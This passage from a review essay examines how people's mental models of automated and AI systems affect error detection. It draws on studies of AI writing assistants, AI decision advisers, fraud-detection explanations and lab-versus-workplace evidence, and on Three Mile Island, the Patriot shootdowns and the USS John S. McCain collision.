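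Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much. People who watched the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of ratings. However, everyone noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. The researchers also suggest that the better-informed writers may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its grammar.

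The video's content may also explain the result. It described how the assistant produced and filtered suggestions, but apparently not the step that added the mistakes. Someone who learns that an assistant filters its suggestions might reasonably expect them to contain fewer mistakes. The test did not ask when mistakes occurred, so a writer could get full marks without knowing anything about the error boundary. Recognising that a verb does not agree with its subject also requires knowing grammar, which an explanation of language models does not teach.

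### Two AI advisers with different maps

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) told people more about how the AI went wrong. Eighty people acted online as managers of a relief team in a city hit by a storm. In each of 12 rounds, they decided where to put food and a generator. One AI agent advised on the food and another on the generator, and each gave the manager a map that combined information about flooding and no-go areas. Both agents were right half the time.

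The two agents' maps always matched for half the managers and could conflict for the rest. Within each group, the researchers told half the managers how the agents processed information and how this affected the maps, to help them identify the source of errors.

This information did not affect the quality of decisions when the maps matched. Knowing when a system fails is of limited use without an alternative, and in half the rounds both maps were wrong, so a manager who suspected an error had no correct map to use instead.

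When the maps conflicted, a manager could find the correct information by choosing the right map. But the uninformed managers made better decisions on average. They looked at more information and took longer to decide. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict had made the uninformed managers vigilant, and that the informed managers did worse at first because of an "illusion of understanding".

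The informed managers then improved by about 1.03 percentage points per round, compared with 0.57 for the uninformed. This gap of 0.46 could easily be chance, because each figure has a margin of about 0.4 either way, apparently one standard error. Narayanan and Feigh's conclusion that an accurate model improves decisions over time is therefore too strong, even though the informed managers' trend was statistically significant and the uninformed managers' was not. They acknowledge that an experiment with many more rounds could show whether the informed managers eventually overtake the others.

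The statistical analysis is also flawed. One comparison of decision times between two groups of 20 people gives a test statistic of 50.25, but it cannot exceed 39 if each of the 40 people counts once. The analysis must have treated each person's 12 decisions as separate observations. Because people differ from one another, this makes a chance difference between groups look more convincing than it is.

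Informed managers accepted the agents' suggestions more often, decided faster, and reported less effort when the maps conflicted. However, they were no better at accepting only the correct suggestions. Narayanan and Feigh did not test what managers had learned from the instructions, so it is unknown whether those with the most accurate models did best.

### Knowing where to look for mistakes

The results of these two experiments are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, the better-informed people did worse on a main measure of quality, and the researchers thought these participants might have been less careful because they felt they understood the system. The informed managers may have recovered because they had learned something about the agents' errors and saw a score after every round, which could show them where to be careful. The writers had learned where suggestions came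 from, but nobody told them how many mistakes they were letting through.

The experiments also measured different kinds of fidelity:

| Experiment | Knowledge involved | Relation to results |
|---|---|---|
| Berry and Broadbent | Predicting the factory's output in many different situations | People with better answers tended to have worse control |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Choosing an action to get a particular result | Improvement weakly predicted whether adjusting the radio seemed worthwhile |
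| Rismani and colleagues | How the assistant produces suggestions | The group with more knowledge left more mistakes |
| Narayanan and Feigh | How the agents' maps go wrong (taught but not tested) | Worse decisions on average when maps conflicted, with improvement over time |

Only Kulesza and colleagues found that a measure of people's knowledge predicted better results, and their questions were about what to do. A structural model can help people work out what to do, but only if it includes the part of the system that matters for that decision.

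Even an accurate model of a system's failures can lead people to miss more of them. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong. Sixteen of the wrong ones are among 30 suggestions of a kind that is easy to recognise, and people who check a suggestion notice 90 percent of errors. Three people might then do as follows:

| What the person knows | Suggestions checked | Average errors caught |
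|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the assistant, so checks everything | 100 | 18 |
| How the assistant works, so trusts it and checks half at random | 50 | 9 |
| Which kind of suggestion is usually wrong, so checks only those | 30 | 14.4 |

The person who knows where the assistant's errors are catches 60 percent more of them, with fewer checks, than the person who knows how the assistant works. The person who knows nothing about the assistant but checks everything catches the most.

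Those last 70 checks catch only 3.6 more errors, or about one for every 19 checks. That may not be worth the effort for a cover letter, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their writers may have been sensibly saving effort. The extra checks would be worthwhile if each took only a glance at a cockpit display and a missed error could cause a crash.

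## The record in industrial plants and military systems

Long before AI assistants existed, industrial companies had to choose between using limited training time to explain how a plant works and using it to teach rules for finding faults. From the 1970s, researchers compared the two approaches in simulated plants. Outside the laboratory, most of what we know about operators' beliefs comes from investigators who reconstructed them after serious incidents.

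### Plant theory or diagnostic rules

Andrew Shepherd and colleagues (1977) taught people to diagnose faults from the control panel of a simulated chemical plant. One group went straight to practice. A theory group first learned a simplified account of the plant's flows and control loops. A third group learned the same account and also practised a short list of diagnostic rules.

One of these rules covered a vessel that was too full but had little liquid flowing out. Either a pump had failed or a valve had stuck shut, so if the valves were working, the trainee should suspect the pump. Another rule, which applied only to this plant, was that a fault in the heat exchangers would disturb column A but not column B, while a fault in the reactor would disturb both.

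The rules group did best on faults that had not come up in practice, and the theory alone had some effect. Since the rules group had also learned the theory, the experiment does not show that rules can replace it. The rules also contain a good deal of structural knowledge. Whoever wrote the rule about the two columns had to know how a fault spreads through the plant, while the trainee was simply given the conclusion.

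It may seem odd that rules should help with unfamiliar faults, but a good rule narrows the search even when the trainee has never seen the answer. Suppose a plant has 16 possible faults and each reading rules out half of those that remain. The trainee needs four readings:

16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

Someone who has instead memorised what ten of the faults look like will recognise those ten quickly but have nothing to compare the other six with.

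Nancy Morris found even less benefit from theory. In *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (Morris, 1983), a doctoral thesis, people ran a simulation called PLANT, in which fluid flows through tanks connected by valves. They tried to keep production up while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. One group received minimal instructions, one also learned the principles by which the system changed over time, and one learned operating procedures instead. The last group learned both, along with how the principles and procedures were related. Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, published the results in a journal:

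| Measure | Effect of teaching principles | Effect of teaching procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Production | None found | None found |
| Stability of control | None found | More stable |
| Diagnosis of unfamiliar failures | None found | None found |

A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, so the instructions had changed what people knew but not how much they produced. This resembles the sugar factory, where verbal instruction alone improved people's answers but not their control. People's actions in PLANT also differed from what they said they would do, so interviews may not measure mental models accurately.

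These were simplified plants, and Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, caution that a less realistic simulator may give less valid results. Researchers use simplified plants because a full simulator is expensive, takes a long time to learn, and usually suits only the few people who operate the real plant. A finding of no difference can also mean that the difference was too small for the experiment to detect.

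In *A Human Factors Approach to Managing Competency in Handling Process Control Disturbances*, Embrey (2009) reviewed research on how operators diagnose faults, after working on the training issues raised by the fatal 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. He writes that early studies suggested operators rely mostly on rules of thumb, while later studies indicated that knowledge of principles was critical. The helpful principles concerned the particular plant (what its main parts are, what flows where, which variable affects which) rather than general chemical engineering.

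In one of the later experiments, people who had learned a "technical story" about a simulated plant diagnosed new faults from a familiar category better than people who had learned diagnostic rules. Neither group could diagnose new faults from an unfamiliar category. Both groups transferred their skill well to a second plant with the same components in a different layout.

The useful theory and the useful rules have much the same content, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kieras's experiments with the phaser bank also support this, because knowing how the controls were connected helped people, while knowing the physics did not. An operator who knows that the reactor affects both columns can work out the rule, but one who already has the rule can use it faster. Embrey recommends teaching both theory and rules, partly because stress seems to disrupt diagnosis by rules less than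 diagnosis from principles.

Companies have had other reasons to teach general theory. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, points out that a theory course is easy to produce by simplifying the chemistry and physics behind the plant's design, and easy to schedule in a classroom. Practice is harder to arrange. Critical events occur only occasionally, and in a slow process the operator may wait several hours to find out whether an action was right. By then the operator may have taken several other actions, and will have trouble telling which one worked.

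Rules have a weakness of their own, which is that two faults may look almost alike. Embrey gives a table of symptoms for an electric pump, from which these three faults come:

| Fault | Pressure before the pump | Pressure after the pump | Flow | Motor current | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor failed | High | Low | Zero | Zero | Silent |
| Filter completely blocked | High | Low | Zero | Low | Rattling |
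| Coupling sheared | High | Low | Zero | Low | Motor hum |

An operator who cannot hear the pump cannot tell the second fault from the third. Embrey warns that people who are under stress or short of time tend to settle on the more common and harmless explanation without looking for the reading that would distinguish it from the dangerous one. Operators did something very similar in the field's best-known industrial accident.

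### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pump that supplied water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that kept the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year, coolant escaped for more than two hours.

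This valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the company had then installed a light in the control room to show the operators its status. But the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

A rough calculation shows how much that misunderstanding can matter. Suppose the valve sticks open once in every 50 times it operates. The signal goes out whether or not the valve sticks, so the light says nothing about the valve's position, and the chance that it is open remains 1 in 50. Now take an operator who believes that the light reports the position correctly 99 percent of the time. For this operator, the chance that the valve is open after the light indicates "closed" is

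(0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. Any later evidence of an open valve has to be about a hundred times stronger to convince this operator than it would if the light had not been there.

The operators also had to judge how much water was in the reactor. No instrument measured the level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. This normally works because plenty of water in the pressurizer means the reactor below is full. It fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. As pressure falls, water in the hot reactor starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge reading rises while the system as a whole is losing water.

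Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned to keep the pressurizer at a specified level, and worried that the system was "going solid", meaning that water would fill it and leave no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

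Most of what the operators saw made sense if the valve was closed:

| Observation | Explanation if the valve was closed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The light indicated "closed" | The valve had closed | The valve had received the signal but stayed open |
| The pressurizer level rose | There was too much water | Steam was pushing water out of the reactor |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve had been leaking slightly for some time | Coolant was pouring through it |
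| Pressure fell | No good explanation | The system had a hole in it |

Too much water in the system should have meant high pressure, but the pressure was falling. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that the operators concentrated on several wrong hypotheses and ignored information that conflicted with their mental model.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. These problems made it harder to notice a reading that did not fit, but they were probably not the main reason the error lasted so long. The leak went on for over two hours, and managers and engineers who joined later also struggled to work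 out what was happening.

Training left the operators badly prepared to explain the falling pressure. They knew in general terms that water boils when the pressure gets too low for its temperature, but the Commission found that nobody had trained them specifically in the danger of this happening in the core. The company believed that water in the core had boiled during an incident the year before. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve also left out the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve.

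The organisations above the operators had received clear warnings, but none reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they too relied on the level. Little harm resulted because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9 percent power. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another utility also identified the problem.

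Other investigations had called operator error the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but thought this did not explain why they had turned it down. Events at Davis-Besse strongly support the Commission's view, because a different crew there made the same inference from the same readings.

Perrow used Three Mile Island as a leading example of interactive complexity, and the pressurizer's behaviour is a case of one part affecting another in an unexpected way. But the operators needed to know only one exception to a rule that usually worked, rather than hundreds of interactions. Javaux found pilots forgetting similar exceptions. The operators could also have managed without knowing the exception if the light had shown the valve's actual position, or if a display of the kind Vicente and Rasmussen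 later proposed had compared the water entering the system with the water leaving it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Crews of the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, may have only seconds to change their minds, whereas operators at Three Mile Island had hours. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both of its crew, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery.

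A Patriot battery's radar tracks airborne objects, and its software compares their speed, height and path with stored descriptions of aircraft and several kinds of missile. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's path fitted the description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The board thought this description was too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming towards them and fired in self-defence.

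The Patriot's software could distinguish most aircraft from most missiles, but some friendly aircraft fell on the wrong side of its error boundary. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), attributes the shootdowns to these misclassified tracks. It also notes that the Patriot had successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while running automatically under an operator's supervision. These successes gave crews who knew about them good reason to trust the system against ballistic missiles, but were poor evidence of how it would classify a friendly aircraft such as a Tornado.

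The British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It considered largely automatic operation suitable for a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board also criticised the poor performance of the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace.

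The proportion of friendly aircraft to missiles affects how far a crew should trust an alarm. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would then raise about four false alarms, and

4 / (9 + 4) ≈ 31 percent

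of its missile alarms would be wrong. A crew could correctly believe that the software almost never misjudged an aircraft and still be far too confident about any particular alarm.

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator objects in time. Cummings and colleagues write that crews typically left it in the automatic mode, and that operators had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. The radar could show false targets when other Patriot batteries were nearby, and 15 seconds was too short to rule these out or to check by other means whether a target was friendly.

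The mode determines what happens when an operator is unsure. Suppose an operator can identify six of ten doubtful targets within 15 seconds and does nothing about the other four. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire at those four, but in automatic mode it fires at all of them. The operator has the same mental model and the same information in both cases. A better understanding of the software's weaknesses would help only if it gave the operator a reason to reject the doubtful targets within the time limit.

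Hawley and colleagues explain why operators may not develop that understanding. Like Bainbridge, they object to leaving people with whatever tasks the designers could not automate. If those tasks do not fit together, an operator sees only fragments of the process and may be unable to form a suitable mental model of it. Monitoring a screen when little is happening does not help much either, because even highly motivated people find it hard to watch effectively for more than about half an hour.

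Cummings and colleagues report that, in its own review after the war, the Army admitted that there was no standard for Patriot training, that the procedures for the automatic mode were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. The review also described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system, but that doesn't show how accurate they believed it was. Some operators may have thought that the classifications were always right, while others may have had doubts but no time to act on them. To tell these groups apart, someone would have had to show crews recorded tracks, with no time limit, and ask which ones the software would misclassify.

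### The USS John S. McCain

The crew of the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer, misunderstood a much simpler machine. The ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the accident in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), and the Navy published its own report in 2017.

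The ship's bridge had touch screens from which sailors at different stations could control the rudder and the two propellers. Shortly before the collision, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to hold the course and manage the speed at the same time. He ordered a sailor at the neighbouring lee helm station to take over the speed. Steering control also moved to the lee helm during the transfer, and nobody noticed.

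The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported that the ship had lost steering. The rudder was still working. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right, and when control moved it returned to the centre, so the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered the ship to slow. The sailor at the lee helm thought he was slowing both propellers, but their controls were not linked, and he slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept pushing, which turned the ship further left and into the tanker's path. About three minutes passed between the helmsman's report and the collision.

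The crew therefore had two false beliefs, about where the steering was and about what the speed control did. Neither required much knowledge to correct. If either of two stations can control the rudder and each propeller, there are

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

possible arrangements, and the captain wanted one of them. This is a tiny system next to an autopilot with a hundred or more rules. But a user model has to include which station controls the rudder, and the sailors needed to see that state at a glance.

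The Safety Board found that the steering system was in a backup mode that let one station take control without agreement from the other, and that the design of the touch screens made the errors more likely. But it gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. According to the Navy's report, several sailors on the bridge lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer control. Some had come temporarily from another ship with a noticeably different steering console, and people responsible for the training did not understand the system well enough either. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

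### What contributed to each failure

The same five influences appear in all three cases, but they did not matter equally:

| | Three Mile Island | Patriot | USS John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | More than 100 alarms, but over two hours to find the leak | About 15 seconds to reject a decision | About three minutes, in a busy shipping lane |
| **System complexity** | Water level could rise during a leak | Broad rules that some friendly aircraft matched | Few arrangements, but control could move unintentionally |
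| **Opacity** | No direct sign of the valve's position or the core's water level | False targets, and no shared picture of the airspace | Changes of control were easy to miss |
| **Training** | Nothing specific about boiling in the core | No common standard, and an emphasis on trust | Some sailors did not know how to transfer control |
| **Organisation** | Warnings never reached the operators | Unclear procedures for the automatic mode | Weak oversight of training and procedures |

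One way to weigh these influences is to ask which single change would probably have prevented each accident. At Three Mile Island, either a light connected to the valve itself or an hour's teaching about rising level and falling pressure might have been enough. Opacity and training therefore seem to have mattered more there than the difficulty of the task. For the Patriot, a longer time limit would have helped only if the crew had a way to identify the aircraft, so we have to consider the short time and the missing information together. On the McCain, a few minutes' practice in transferring control would have helped a great deal.

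The USS John S. McCain collision does not fit well with the view that complexity itself distorts mental models, because the crew badly misunderstood a system with very few states. A small mental model would have been enough for that crew, but even a small model has to be taught.

The organisational failures explain why the other failures went uncorrected. Engineers knew about the misleading water level more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and an operator there had complained about the control room in 1978. In both cases, the organisation did not pass on this knowledge or act on it.

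### Newer military decision aids

All three accidents involved automation that followed fixed rules. Designers have since given operators software that proposes plans, but in early versions, reducing operators' workload could also reduce their understanding of the problem. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave detailed information about missiles and missions and did a little filtering. The other showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary tests, military personnel generally agreed that the first display caused too much work, but felt that the second did not give them enough detail to understand the problem completely.

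In an experiment on a planned version of the Tomahawk missile, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Their performance and their awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16, whether events came quickly or slowly. The missiles presumably followed the same rules however many there were, so this is evidence about task complexity. But awareness of the situation means knowing what is happening now, and an operator can lose track of 16 missiles while still understanding how each one behaves.

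In 2005, Hawley and colleagues expected computers to take over more rule-based work, while people kept the work of solving problems in unfamiliar situations. This was reasonable, because decades of research had made little progress in getting machines to solve such problems. AI systems can now plan and solve unfamiliar problems, so an officer or plant engineer may receive advice on the work that people were expected to keep. The Patriot and Tomahawk findings cannot show how well these users understand the advice. To find out, researchers would need to test how well users can predict what the AI tools will do.

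### Learning from accidents

Accidents give a distorted picture of operators' mental models because investigators mostly study failures. Embrey observes that most plants keep no record of the disturbances their operators handle successfully. Suppose a relief valve sticks open 1,000 times across an industry and the operators misread it every time, but in 990 cases somebody closes the block valve before any harm is done. Investigators would study the other ten cases and correctly find a false belief behind every accident. But operators held the same belief in the 990 harmless cases, and the accidents differed from those cases in how soon somebody closed the block valve.

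Operators can have an accident despite an accurate model of the system, or work safely for years with a poor one because they never meet the situation that would expose it. We can't tell how much a false belief raises the risk of an accident without knowing what the successful crews believed. Davis-Besse is valuable because it is a rare record of operators who apparently made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island without a serious accident.

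Hindsight can also make an operator's belief seem careless when it may have been the most reasonable one available in the control room. Investigators at Three Mile Island knew from the start that the valve had been open, so the falling pressure seemed an obvious clue to them. They also had data from a recorder that the manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's startup and never removed. They could read the measurements in order and without time pressure, while the operators had a jammed printer and several instruments whose readings had gone off the scale.

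Investigators also have to infer beliefs from what people did and what they remembered later. The operators' decision to cut the flow of emergency water is good evidence that they thought there was too much water in the system, but weaker evidence of what they thought about the valve at each moment. Survivors' memories may have changed once they learned what had really happened.

Embrey suggests that experienced operators keep diaries of the disturbances they deal with, including those that have no consequences, and that employers give them time for this at the end of each shift. He wants the diaries for training, but if operators wrote down what they thought was wrong before they found out, researchers could also use the entries to see how often people with mistaken beliefs still bring a plant safely under control.

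## How far laboratory results carry over to working systems

Unlike accident investigators, who study real operators, experimenters can choose what participants know and repeat the same emergency, but they usually do this with volunteers and a system built for the experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons results from AI trials may not apply elsewhere, including short artificial tasks, unrepresentative participants and systems that change quickly. About a third of the reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

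The simulated inspection line and a real workplace differ in almost every condition that could affect a mental model:

| Condition | Inspection line | Airliner or industrial plant | Where an accurate model is easier to form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to learn | One or two clauses | A hundred or more in one autopilot | Laboratory |
| Share of cases that fail | About 20% | Often far below 1% | Laboratory |
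| Feedback | Right answer after every part | Often late, ambiguous or absent | Laboratory |
| Experience | One session | Often years | Workplace |
| Training | Brief instructions | Courses, manuals and simulators | Workplace |
| Teamwork | None | Colleagues who may notice a mistake | Usually the workplace |
| Time pressure | Little | Seconds to hours | Depends on the emergency |
| Changes to the system | None, or one planned update | Updates, sometimes with several versions in use | Laboratory |

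Simple laboratory tasks deliberately leave out many of the conditions in which working systems operate. Bansal and colleagues wrote the rule that determined when Marvin, the AI system in their experiment, made errors. They therefore knew exactly what an accurate mental model would contain, and they could add a clause to the rule without changing anything else. Researchers can't make such an isolated change to an airliner in service. The objection to simple tasks is that the conditions they omit, most clearly the rarity of failures, may be the ones that make real systems hard to understand.

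### How often an operator meets a rare failure

In 100 trials with a 20 percent error rate, a volunteer sees about 20 failures. Now suppose a working system misbehaves only under a condition that arises once in 1,000 uses. The chance that an operator with 500 uses has met it at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent. One encounter may not be enough to learn from, and the chance of at least two is only 9 percent. An operator would need about 3,000 uses for a 95 percent chance of meeting the condition once. At two uses a day and 200 working days a year, that takes seven and a half years.

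These figures are based on the assumption that every operator is equally likely to meet the condition. In practice, a pilot who often flies to one awkward airport may meet it every month while a colleague never does.

An employer can learn about a rare failure much sooner than an individual operator can. If the condition that causes it arises once in 1,000 uses, a hundred operators with 500 uses each would meet it about 50 times in total, but about 61 of them would never see it. Those 61 would learn about it only if the others reported it and somebody passed the reports on, which did not happen before the Three Mile Island accident.

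Experimenters make failures common because rare ones take so long to study. If an AI fails once in 1,000 uses and each use takes ten seconds, a volunteer would need more than eight hours to see about three failures. But Javaux described people forgetting rare exceptions, and common failures give them no chance to forget. A volunteer whose AI fails one time in five sees only about four correct answers between failures, which is hardly enough to forget that failures happen. A short experiment of this kind would miss Javaux's effect completely, so it could not show how large the effect is.

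### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Researchers seldom check whether a more realistic version of an experiment produces the same result. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) did so in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, with three professional fraud analysts who had taken part in an earlier study. The analysts reviewed online purchases that a fraud-detection model had found hard to classify.

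In the earlier study, half the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual rate for such purchases, 15 percent. They also let the analysts refer a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and counted what mistakes cost the shop. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost $300, while declining a legitimate one cost $80.

The earlier study had found that analysts were faster but much less accurate when they saw the model's risk score, and that explanations of the score restored much of the lost accuracy. The new results were different:

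| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Revenue lost through mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 79 | 77% | 9.5% |
| Details and risk score | 51 | 82% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three kinds) | 58–67 | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% |
| Details, score and an irrelevant explanation | 62 | 81% | 9.7% |

The score now made the analysts faster and more accurate, but the explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. The irrelevant explanations, which cited facts such as the last two digits of an internet address, did about as well as the real ones. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost.

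Accuracy also means something different when fraud is less common. An analyst who approved every purchase, and so caught no fraud, would have been right 50 percent of the time in the earlier study and 85 percent in the new one, a higher accuracy than any in the table.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change reversed the conclusion. The analysts also saw the purchase details alone first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed. Three analysts are also too few to generalise about fraud analysts. But the conclusion about explanations changed even though the same people did the same kind of work, so hiring experts does not by itself make an experiment realistic.

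### Predicting an AI and taking its advice

People at work usually have to make their own decisions, so a prediction test is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two kinds of task lead to the same conclusions.

Two experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice with explanations. Some explanations showed four meals that the AI rated as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had detected.

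| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The prediction task did not indicate that one explanation would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes. People's opinions in the decision task were misleading, because they preferred the explanation with which they caught fewer mistakes. A designer who relied on preferences from the prediction task would have chosen the better explanation by luck.

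Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas people judging a meal can ignore it. They also had 11 people judge the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The group was small and mostly graduate students, but talking about an explanation may well make people examine it more carefully. If so, think-aloud studies can overstate how much of a mental model people use when they work in silence.

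The team repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The repeats do not show that the findings apply beyond photographs of food, but the fraud experiment provides some evidence from a real job that they do. With one kind of explanation, the analysts said they were sure of 36 percent of their decisions, compared with 24 percent when they saw only the score, but their decisions were no better.

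Prediction tests are still useful for measuring fidelity. A high score shows that people can predict what the system will do when asked, but they may not use that knowledge when they need it, as happened with some of Sarter and Woods's pilots.

A few researchers have replaced the volunteers with software in early tests. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simple learning programs in place of people to test which explanations suited which tasks. Of the 17 differences between explanations that the programs predicted, seven appeared among real users and none was reversed. Among the better-scoring half of users, 13 appeared. Many of the other users seem to have been guessing, and people who guess do equally badly with any explanation. The programs therefore showed what attentive people could gain, which was more than people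 gained on average.

### When experts do better

Trained operators might avoid some of the problems that volunteers have. Researchers have debated this in relation to the "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to this theory, the more of a job a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails, partly because they have lost track of what is happening. In a laboratory study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people doing a simulated air traffic task were slower to resolve conflicts the automation had missed if it normally did more of the work.

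In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear crews work through realistic procedures in a full simulator with different amounts of computer support. Contrary to the laboratory results, the crews' awareness of the situation improved as support increased. Their handling of failures did not get worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the theory, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed while the computer support kept working. Good support should help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the theory is about what happens when the support itself fails, so their objection seems right. They also noted that the crews' own ratings suggested the crews felt more detached with more automation.

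Another objection was that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. But knowing which readings matter is part of a mental model of the plant, so the result is still some evidence that more automation need not make an expert's model worse. The study had only eight crews in each condition. If each comparison was between the same eight crews with different support, the study had a good chance of detecting only very large differences, of more than about one standard deviation.

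Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 studies, but they acknowledge that none included real operators in complex workplaces. They consider it an open question how far laboratory results carry over to working systems.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 railway signallers in Britain who had each worked for at least five years with software that sets routes for trains. The software does not indicate which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate it from experience. Those who intervened least were more likely to say they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions.

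Laboratory studies have usually found that reliability matters most for trust, whereas understanding was the strongest factor among the signallers. The two findings may be compatible. Experimenters deliberately vary the reliability of their systems, but the signallers all used the same dependable software, so reliability could not explain much of the difference in their trust.

Balfe and colleagues relied on the signallers' own ratings of their understanding. They also compared 19 statements across three kinds of activity and found significant differences in nine of the 57 comparisons, when about three would be likely by chance. Still, signallers could overrule the software on one stretch of track and leave it running elsewhere, which laboratory automation rarely allows. This gives people an easy way to act on partial knowledge of where a system goes wrong.

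### Simulated small worlds

Dörner and Brehmer (1993), in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*, recommended computer simulations as a compromise between simple tasks and real workplaces. In these simulations, a person manages connected variables that keep changing, such as those of a small town or a forest fire. The sugar factory and Morris's simulated plant are small examples. The experimenter writes the equations and so knows the system's true structure, but the person has to deal with delays and side effects that the inspection line lacks.

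Funke's *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* describes a way to measure mental models with such simulations. People first explore an unfamiliar system and draw a diagram of what affects what. They then try to bring the system to a target state. The researcher can score the diagram against the system's equations and separately score how well people controlled the system.

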